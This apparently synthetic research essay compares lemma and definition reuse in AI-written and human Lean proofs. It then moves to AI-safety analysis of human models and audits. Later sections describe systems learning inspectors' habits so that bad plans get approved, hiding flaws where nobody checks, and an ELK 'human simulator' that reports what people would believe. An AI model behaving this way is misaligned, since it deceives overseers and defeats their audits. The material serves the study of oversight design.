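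### Repetition inside a formal proof

Aryal measures reuse by comparing each proof with other versions of itself, so the result depends less on the style of any particular human library.

Aryal measures three lengths for each proof, starting from the fully spelled-out version that Lean checks. For the first, a program removes all the author's intermediate claims and copies each claim's proof to every place that uses it. For the second, it restores only the claims that save space. For the third, it names any repeated piece if doing so makes the proof shorter overall, whether or not the author named it.

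Suppose the author's claims shorten a proof from 800 steps to 400, and the best naming the program can find shortens it to 200. The author has achieved one of two possible halvings, or half of the available compression. Aryal's figures of 31% for OpenAI's library and 73% for Mathlib are shares of this kind.

Automation accounts for part of the gap. Lean's automatic commands can write long, repetitive arguments into a proof, and an author can't name a piece in the middle of one. In proofs without these commands, the share is 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib. To check whether Mathlib's careful editing explains the rest, Aryal added human code from two research efforts, where the share was 61% overall and 82% without automation. Mathlib's editing alone therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

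On average, the best naming would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 8% and Mathlib's by about 3%, and the useful claims already in them save about 2% in both. The difference is more noticeable in claims that save nothing. Of the OpenAI proofs with at least ten steps, 40% are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in the human research code. Most of the added length comes from claims that a proof uses only once. For example, a proof that a ≤ c + 1, given a ≤ b and b ≤ c, might first state and name the fact that a ≤ c. This makes the proof longer but may help a reader follow it.

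Further checks did not support several of Aryal's first impressions. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, but mostly because they use more automation. The intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs seemed to offer slightly more scope for saving length, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. After 67 projects, OpenAI's lemmas seemed to save more length than Mathlib's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after 94. Unused assumptions are more common in OpenAI's proofs than in Mathlib, but about as common as in the human research code.

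Aryal first found that OpenAI's steps were no more surprising than Mathlib's own under a statistical model of Mathlib's proofs. But proofs with wasteful claims contain many easily predicted steps, and once Aryal set them aside, OpenAI's proofs were more surprising.

The choice of names bears more directly on vocabulary. A simple language model trained on Mathlib's source code needs an average of 5.15 bits per token for Mathlib code it has not seen, and 7.00 for OpenAI's code. The names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions account for 76% of the gap. But human research code takes 6.67 bits, and the parts written for later inclusion in Mathlib take 5.15. Most of the difference in names therefore seems to reflect Mathlib's conventions, which people working elsewhere don't follow closely either.

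The reuse measure can't show whether AI provers arrive at the same general ideas as people. It counts only identical repeats, while a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that a proof applies to several different cases.

### Reuse across a library

In their *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino looked for reuse across whole libraries. They compared three human-written libraries (Mathlib, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics) with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. The AI-written libraries have more *inline claims*, which are intermediate facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use them. Their proofs are also longer, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written libraries.

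The table also includes Mathlib's own archive of one-off proofs and counterexamples, which people write and review outside the main library.

| | Human-written libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs | AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Theorems with an inline claim | 10–21% | 31% | 25–49% |
| Declarations that are instances | 5.4–10.7% | 6.4% | 0.8–3.2% |
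| Declarations marked private | 1.1–4.1% | 3.3% | 14.0–37.1% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 19% | 44–54% |

The one-off proofs have about as many inline claims as the AI-written libraries closest to Mathlib. Someone who wants a single result has little reason to turn each step into a lemma for others, so purpose may explain much of the difference in inline claims.

Purpose doesn't explain the differences in the last three rows, because there the one-off proofs resemble the rest of Mathlib. An *instance* registers a structure as an example of a general concept. Once someone registers the integers as a ring, for example, every theorem about rings applies to them automatically. A *private* declaration is one that no other file can use. An *explicit argument* is something the user of a theorem must supply, even though Lean can often work it out. The AI-written libraries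 therefore connect their material less closely to general concepts and make less of it available to other files.

CSLib and the AI-written library CSLib Frontier cover the same subject. CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem, compared with 1.61 in CSLib Frontier. Instances make up 6.2% of CSLib's declarations and 0.8% of CSLib Frontier's. But the two libraries also differ in size and aims, and Asher and Pellegrino do not consider seven libraries enough to estimate the effect of authorship. They count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even when AI tools drafted some of it, so their comparison partly measures the effect of review.

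In wording, the AI-written libraries are about as close to Mathlib as PhysLib and CSLib are. A statistical model of Mathlib's text needs 7.9 to 9.4 bits per token to encode the four AI-written libraries, compared with 8.8 for PhysLib and 9.8 for CSLib. Asher and Pellegrino left this measure out of their main results because it mostly reflects vocabulary, which depends heavily on subject. But CSLib and CSLib Frontier, which cover the same subject, also have similar scores, at 9.8 and 9.4. CSLib Frontier builds on CSLib, so it has probably taken over some of its vocabulary.

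### Local definitions in OpenAI's ten proofs

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of which had been open for decades. Lean checked all the proofs. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined the twelve short files that state the results without proving them. The files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own. Every file imports Mathlib, but Kallel and El Louadi report that none uses Mathlib's definitions of the notions at issue.

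The number of definitions varies widely between files. A file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems. A file on the closest vector problem has 40 for four theorems, including its own versions of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Two other files have three definitions each.

Local definitions make the statements harder to trust, because a reader has to compare each definition with the standard one. One file defines property (T), which concerns how a group can act on Hilbert spaces. The definition considers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group, meaning the same level in Lean's hierarchy of types. Lean accepts the definition, but an expert has to decide whether the restriction changes what the theorem means. OpenAI's records describe the project as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean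 that no human expert checked the statements, although they acknowledge that the label doesn't prove nobody read them.

These files show an AI system rewriting human definitions, which is different from inventing concepts. Turing machines, NP and property (T) are standard notions. A solution to a problem that people posed also has to state their question, so its statement will use human concepts even if the prover would otherwise use different ones. The count of local definitions doesn't cover the proofs, which are 379 times as large as the statements.

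Kallel and El Louadi also don't say how many of the 218 definitions have a counterpart in Mathlib. Some local definitions are normal in statements written by people. For example, problems for Lean's public benchmark for AI provers should be ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup".

### Explaining the difference

AI provers may tend to use a different vocabulary from people. The Euclid results are fairly stable across runs and models. Aryal found a further sign of a difference in the kinds of steps that proofs contain. Even after reducing each use of automation to a single step, Aryal found that the mix of steps in OpenAI's projects was 3.7 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were. For human research code, the figure was 1.1. But this comparison doesn't control for subject, and different areas of mathematics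 call for different steps.

The evidence better fits a more modest version of this explanation, in which the provers mostly use human concepts but rely less on the layers of named results that people have built on them. Their proofs are closer to the unwrapped form. Li and colleagues suggest that people establish and cite theorems partly to save mental effort, while nothing in particular leads a model to favour later items when everything it can cite is in one list. If they are right, the difference comes from the prover's needs as well as from the mathematics.

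Training may also discourage reuse, because it rewards only correctness in provers like those whose proofs Gu and colleagues shortened. A one-line citation and a fifty-line rederivation of the same result earn the same reward if Lean accepts both. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd makes the same point about legibility in an essay on OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations (Gamburd 2026, in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

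AI systems can write in a more human style when the task requires it. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that takes fragments of generated proofs, generalises them into lemmas that suit the surrounding library and rewrites the proofs to use them. The system improved most clearly on the comparison method in readability, lemma design, proof structure and the use of existing mathematics. This suggests that the usual style comes at least partly from what people ask the systems to do.

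Reward from a proof checker can't be the direct cause in the Euclid experiment, because the models wrote those proofs in English and no checker rewarded them, though habits from earlier training might have carried over. A cleaner test would be to train two provers identically, except that only one is also rewarded for reusing results, and compare what they cite.

A rule of brevity is itself a reward of this kind. Citing Mathlib is an easy way to shorten a proof if the library's own length isn't counted. A developer who applied such a rule to an AI prover would push it towards names chosen by people that it might not otherwise have used.

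The effect of prompting is less clear. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer well-established propositions, its overlap with Heath changed by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Giving the model a separate table of theorem statements from earlier books had a larger but still small effect, at 19% to 23% of a standard deviation, and between 42% and 48% of its citations still went to the foundations. The improvement from the table suggests that the earlier theorems may have been harder to consult in the main experiment, which would have favoured the definitions.

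*AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, warns its agents not to write out a property when the library has a name for it. For example, if a theorem says that e is "idempotent (i.e., e^2 = e)", the Lean version should use the library's term. The warning suggests that agents sometimes write the equation instead. But the original text contains both the term and the equation, so the agents may only be copying one of them.

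The local definitions in OpenAI's ten proofs could also be a side effect of making the statements easy to check. OpenAI supplied its short statement files for Comparator, a program that confirms that a long proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists this among Comparator's guarantees. A separate statement file must define any notion that Mathlib lacks, and its author might also define familiar notions so that the whole statement can be read in one place. This could explain many of the 218 definitions, but not the inline claims in AI-written libraries, because those claims are inside proofs.

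Finally, the human writing used in these comparisons may be unusual. Heath's text follows one ancient way of organising geometry, and nobody in the study asked modern mathematicians to prove the same propositions from the same list. Their overlap with Heath might also be well below 0.68. Mathlib's contributors have spent years revising it for reuse, and people write differently elsewhere, as both the human research code and the one-off proofs show.

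Purpose and the choice of baseline probably explain much of the difference in names and inline claims. They explain less convincingly the shortage of instances, the large number of private declarations, and the reuse gap between OpenAI's proofs and human research code. Training is a plausible cause of these last three, but none of the four studies isolates its effect.

### A prover without human data

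The models in these studies learned from human text, which almost certainly included Euclid, even though the experiment withheld the human proofs. Their use of human concepts therefore doesn't show that any capable reasoner would arrive at those concepts, and their departures from human style are equally weak evidence about what a prover would do without human examples.

The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that removes those examples. Gamburd reports that Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the program that taught itself chess without human games. A prover with no outside data or theory would be given the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement in number theory, as Ramanujan originally stated it, and would have to determine whether it is true. Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail, both on this conjecture and on most theorems whose known proofs depend on large bodies of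 abstract theory. Success would show only that the prover had found some route to the answer, and someone would still have to examine the definitions it had introduced.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a smaller-scale system that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and picking out useful theorems, which it can then cite as lemmas. The system found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some benchmark problems written by people. Ota and colleagues take the solved problems as a sign that some of its theorems are meaningful to mathematicians. This gives some support to the view that useful results don't need a human source. It doesn't establish that the system and mathematicians share a vocabulary, because two provers can solve the same problem with different lemmas.

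*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) tests whether a system can formulate and connect two definitions of the Euler characteristic from data about polyhedra, using no mathematics beyond linear algebra. In its simplest form, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and it is also 2 for every other convex polyhedron. The experiment looks directly for a definition, as a test of vocabulary must. But the designers knew which concept they were looking for and supplied the kind of data in which people had found it.

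A full test would need a prover that had learned from no human proofs, textbooks or libraries. A general language model without access to Mathlib wouldn't qualify, because it would have learned mathematical terms from its training text. The prover would also need a reason to make definitions, such as limited time or a penalty for length. Without one, it might define nothing, and the result would be little evidence of which definitions are useful.

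The experimenters would have to vary the starting language. One copy of the prover might begin with AND, OR and NOT, another with NAND, and a third with a deliberately awkward set of primitives. If all three introduced a definition of exclusive-or, the starting primitives would be an unlikely explanation. The experimenters would also have to vary memory and search methods, because a definition that saves effort for one machine can slow down another.

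Choosing the problems is harder. A list of theorems that people care about would favour the definitions people use to prove them, while randomly generated statements might have too little pattern for any definitions to be useful. Using problems from several sources, such as physical simulations, games and the prover's own earlier results, would at least show how much the vocabulary depends on the source. Natural latents suggest that it will depend somewhat, since parity was worth naming in only one of the two pairs of rooms.

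The experimenters would then have to compare definitions by meaning, since the prover's names would be arbitrary. They could count two definitions as the same if a short proof showed them to be equivalent. They would need a looser standard to count exclusive-or and "if and only if" as the same, because the two give opposite answers. With any standard, they would have to check how often unrelated definitions passed it by chance, and how often separate groups of mathematicians agreed.

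## Whether a chosen vocabulary counts as a model of humans

If an experiment like this found that some useful definitions are specific to humans, a developer would still need to know whether giving them to a system does any harm. A system with a model of humans could use it to win approval for bad work, and could do more damage if something went wrong. A list of definitions may contain too little information about people to create either risk, even if people chose every definition.

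### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge outcomes, such as approving a plan that looks good after an hour's reading. They argue that a human model captures these procedures, so a system that has one can learn to satisfy them without giving people what they would want.

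Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that audits become less independent. Before using a system to plan a real city's transit network, a developer would run it on invented cities and have people inspect the plans. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the approved plans are then good. If the system knows enough about the inspectors to get 60% of its bad plans approved, only one approved plan in seven is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers instead of the subject, so that a high score reveals less about what the student knows.

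Leaving out the human model doesn't make the audit fully independent. When inspectors find a flaw, the developers change the system, and after many rounds of this they may settle on a version whose flaws inspectors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They expect it to be weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself searches for outputs that its model predicts the inspectors will favour, because the system searches far more often than inspectors audit it.

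Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system with detailed information about people. If a bug reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to satisfy human preferences would work against them, while a puzzle-solving system would only fail at puzzles. A system that accurately encodes people's values also gives outsiders something to threaten. And a good psychological model would help a faulty system manipulate people by predicting which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They think only a small change in design separates modelling people from manipulating them.

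Two further concerns depend on how closely a model resembles a person, and neither seems relevant to a list of definitions. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own.

### Leaks and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive. They accept that a system without human models may be hard to use well, and that even tasks that seem independent of humans reveal some information about the people who set them. A transit system is hard to specify without describing its passengers, and a puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. By the same reasoning, a reference language that people designed also reveals something about them, though Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss that case.

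In 2021 Garrabrant debated the subject with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah argued that systems model humans to different degrees, depending mainly on their task (a little for physics, a lot for marketing) and much less on whether people supply the feedback.

Shah accepted during the conversation that people give much more information about themselves when they reward a system for how it reached its results, and not only for the results. For physics, Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people by ten, but admitted that the number was made up. For marketing, it might add only 1%.

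Both of them provisionally accepted that nobody has a good way to judge reasoning without relying on people. A rule that rewards short proofs looks like an attempt at one, although neither of them mentioned it. It judges the steps of an argument, and a machine can apply it. Information about people can enter only through the decision to use the rule and through the language used to measure length.

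Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of work might enable researchers to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system that is allowed to model people does so for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. By this standard, a vocabulary of mathematical definitions is probably harmless, because reasoning that uses it would still look like mathematics. A planning vocabulary that includes "anger" or "trust" would make it harder to tell whether the system is reasoning about people.

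Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and considered plans that rely on it more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also expected ignorance of people to give less protection in much more capable systems, because a system that seeks resources would benefit from learning about the people around it. Garrabrant agreed that systems ignorant of people could only be a temporary measure, but wanted researchers to work on both approaches because their risks differ.

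Critics also object that hiding facts about people is security through obscurity, which may fail as systems get better at inferring the hidden facts. The things people make show which concepts come naturally to them. The objection applies directly to reference languages because a library of definitions records such concepts.

### How much a vocabulary can reveal

The number of possible vocabularies limits how much information about people the choice of one can leak. Suppose a developer picks 100 primitives from a public list of 10,000 candidates. There are about 2^803 possible selections, so the choice carries at most about 800 bits, roughly the size of 100 characters of plain text. If the system's other inputs contain no information about people, nothing it computes can contain more than about 800 bits of such information.

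The 800-bit limit doesn't include code lengths. If the developer also assigns each of the 100 primitives one of sixteen code lengths, that adds at most 400 bits. The limit also treats the list of candidates as already known, though the list may itself come from human textbooks. The length of the definitions in a bare machine language gives a limit that doesn't depend on a list. If each of the 100 definitions takes 50 bits, the vocabulary carries at most 5,000 bits.

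The actual leak of information about humans is smaller if any builder would have made some of the same choices. *Side-channels*, a post about keeping facts about the world from an AI system, proposes a test of this kind, which is whether the system's inputs would be just as likely if octopus minds in a universe with different physics had built it. Self-play games of Go pass this test, but text from the web fails.

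In the discussion of *Side-channels*, a commenter argues that even a standard computer format for numbers leaks a few bits with every design choice, such as whether to have a negative zero. The reply is that many of these choices are natural. For example, at least 10% of alien computers might share the format's special treatment of very small numbers, in which case finding this feature in a system reveals at most 3.3 bits about who built it.

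The same reasoning applies to primitives. If any builder would have included 80 of the 100, the other 20 carry at most about 204 bits. This is a more exact way to ask whether a machine that had never seen a human explanation would adopt the same terms.

A large library or a language model can hold far more information. The estimate for the library assumes contributors kept one candidate item in a hundred, the same rate as for the primitives. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to larger ones is an extrapolation. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models with published sizes of up to 1,600 billion parameters.

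| What the developer supplies | Most it can carry, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100 primitives from 10,000 candidates | 800 |
| A library the size of Mathlib, from a hundred times as many candidates | 3.7 million |
| A language model with 1,600 billion parameters | 5.8 trillion |

The library figure covers only the selection of items, and their names and comments would add more. The language-model figure is a capacity for facts of every kind. Most of these probably have nothing to do with how people judge plans, but some may concern the inspectors themselves. Li tests models on the work of individual computer scientists and finds that the models tend to recognise those whose work has had a broad impact.

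These comparisons matter only if the rest of the system is free of human models. A prover built on a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so changing the primitives used to measure its proofs would barely affect how much information it could have about people. For a system with no such training, the vocabulary could be the largest source of that information. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in program-generated virtual environments instead of on human text and video.

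### What 800 bits could do

A leak of even one bit can do harm if it concerns the audit. For example, a system that learns that inspectors never check the night timetable could hide flaws there.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general limit for a similar problem. Analysts often set data aside to test their conclusions, and the test becomes less reliable if information about that data influences the analysis. Suppose the test would fail with probability β if no information had leaked. If k bits about the data have leaked, the analyst has received one of at most 2^k messages. Each message leads to an analysis that would fail with probability β, so the total probability of failure is at most 2^k × β.

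If random test cases in a transit audit miss a bad plan one time in a million, a leak of 10 bits about the cases can raise that chance to at most about one in a thousand. After a leak of 20 bits, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. In the worst case, a leak of 800 bits is therefore far more than enough to remove the guarantee.

In practice, the worst case is unlikely for a fixed vocabulary. If inspectors draw the test cases at random after the developer fixes the primitives, the primitives contain no information about the draw. They could still reveal something about the inspectors' lasting habits, but a developer can infer little about which flaws people miss from the fact that they have a word for exclusive-or.

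The same counting helps to explain why in-loop optimisation is worse. A developer who revises a system after each of a thousand audits, and learns only whether it passed, receives at most 1,000 bits. If a system instead generates a million plans and returns the one that a reader model scores highest, each choice gives it up to 20 bits from the reader model, so fifty returned plans can match the thousand audits. Those bits are also specifically about what the inspectors will think of the plan.

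Dwork and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the outer-loop leak. Their method lets an analyst check conclusions against the reserved data many times. If a conclusion holds, the analyst gets only a one-bit confirmation. If it doesn't, the analyst gets a figure with noise added. Inspectors could likewise report only pass or fail where possible, although this would make it harder for developers to find the cause of a failure.

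### Concepts and reactions

The number of bits matters less than what they describe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People want to ask it whether the diamond is still in the room, even when a thief has tampered with the camera. They train a component called a reporter to answer such questions, using cases where they already know the answer.

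The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which looks up the diamond's location in the system's model of the world and puts it into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

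The translator needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the system's model. The simulator needs a model of the whole person, including how they draw conclusions from a video. A reference language resembles the translator's definitions because it specifies what "diamond" or "ring" means, but not what would convince a reader that a diamond is present or that a proof about rings is correct.

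Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity to favour the translator, since it needs less information about people, but they found a counterexample. The simulator's length depends only on the person, while the translator's grows with the distance between the system's concepts and human ones. Suppose a model of the person takes 10 million bits. If each of a hundred concepts takes 1,000 bits to translate, the translator takes only 100,000. But if the system describes the world in terms of particles and fields, and each concept takes 200,000 bits, the translator takes 20 million, and the penalty would favour the simulator, which is a model of the reader.

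This result applies when brevity is used to choose the system's parts. It doesn't directly affect a rule that measures only finished proofs or plans, but the same problem could arise if a developer trained a component to explain those outputs to people.

A human vocabulary could make the counterexample less likely. If a system builds its plans from human concepts, the translation is short, so a simulator has less of an advantage. A system that reasons in a bare machine language may need the longest translation. Some human vocabulary might therefore reduce the danger from human models. This argument assumes that the system reasons in the language of its outputs, which a rule on outputs can't guarantee.

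Some lists of concepts already contain people's reactions. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that people recognise trees by a procedure that a convincing fake can fool. Training on human text favours learning that procedure over learning what is actually a tree, because the procedure predicts what people will say. A planning vocabulary has the same problem if it defines a "safe stop" as one that people rate as safe. A definition based on lighting, traffic and recorded accidents would still reflect human priorities, but a plan couldn't satisfy it merely by looking safe. Mathlib's definitions also avoid this problem, because they are exact and a proof must actually satisfy them.

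A fixed list of exact definitions therefore seems to raise the concern about audits only slightly. The most likely problem is that familiar words make inspectors less careful. A bug that reversed the rule of brevity would produce needlessly long outputs, which someone would notice. The list would not help much in manipulating anyone unless it included terms for people's emotions and beliefs.

A model that predicts a reader's reactions raises all three concerns. A system can use those predictions to search for plans it expects to pass inspection and to find where a reader stops checking. If a bug reversed the sign of its objective, a system meant to help readers find errors could start hiding them.

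### Three designs compared

A developer could measure brevity in a bare machine language or in a fixed human library, or replace the brevity rule with an explicit model that scores how well a reader would understand the output. The ratings below are inferences from the arguments and evidence above and assume the rest of the system contains no human model.

| Design | Audit independence | Likely readability |
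|---|---|---|
| Bare machine language | Highest, but only if people can audit the output | Poor, except where the system rebuilds familiar definitions |
| Fixed human library | High, if its definitions are exact and fixed in advance | Fair to good for readers who know the library |
| Explicit reader model | Lowest, especially if it predicts approval | Best, as far as the model is accurate |

The bare language makes most sense when a machine can do the auditing. Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, and a simulation can measure how long passengers would wait under a transit plan. Here a system gains nothing by being persuasive, and a vocabulary chosen for readers would leak information about them without much benefit. But someone still has to confirm that the theorem or simulation matches what people wanted, so they need a readable statement of it. Where no mechanical check exists,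 a language's independence from its readers is of little use. If inspectors can't follow any of the plans, they will approve good and bad ones at the same rate, so their approval is no evidence of quality.

The strongest argument for a fixed library is that it can help readers without responding to them. The system may use the word "ring" because it shortens a proof, but it isn't rewarded for putting the word where a tired reader will stop checking. The developer could also remove much of the library's incidental information about people by giving the system numbered definitions, without comments or marks of importance, and having a simple program restore the names before anyone reads the output. The choice and typical size of the definitions would still reflect people, but neither predicts whether a particular reader will accept a particular argument.

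Kumar and Garrabrant might not be satisfied with this compromise. They argue that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and avoid it altogether if it is a bad one. Shah's view that modelling comes in degrees leaves more room for a fixed library, since the benefits of including a small amount of information about human concepts could outweigh the drawbacks.

An explicit reader model may be safer than an implicit one because people can inspect it. A language model that scores text by code length is an implicit reader model, and nobody can easily list what it has learned about readers. A developer could instead train a small separate model to predict one thing, such as whether a mathematics student can follow a step. People could test its predictions, freeze it and keep it away from the part of the system that makes plans. They could also choose inspectors unlike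 the readers it was trained on. This fits Shah's preference for better oversight over ignorance, and the developer could at least see what the system is optimising.

A system is still under pressure to exploit the model of its readers even when people can inspect that model. A system that searches for steps the model rates as easy to follow will also find false steps that seem easy, and people can inspect every prediction without seeing which of the model's errors the search will find. The system may also develop a second, hidden model of its readers if that improves its score. Having the model predict comprehension instead of approval reduces the danger, since a reader who understands a bad plan is more likely to reject it. But a developer can train such a model only on signs of comprehension, such as answers to test questions, and a system can learn to produce those signs in readers who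 don't understand the plan.

An experiment could compare the designs by using each with the same planner, which must have learned nothing from human text. Inspectors would judge its plans for invented cities without knowing which design produced them, and the experimenters would measure the plans' quality separately, for example by simulating passengers' journeys. They would record how many plans the inspectors could judge at all and what share of the approved plans were good. If that share fell as the planner searched harder against the reader model, but stayed level with the fixed library, the library's concepts would be damaging the audit less than predictions of readers' reactions.
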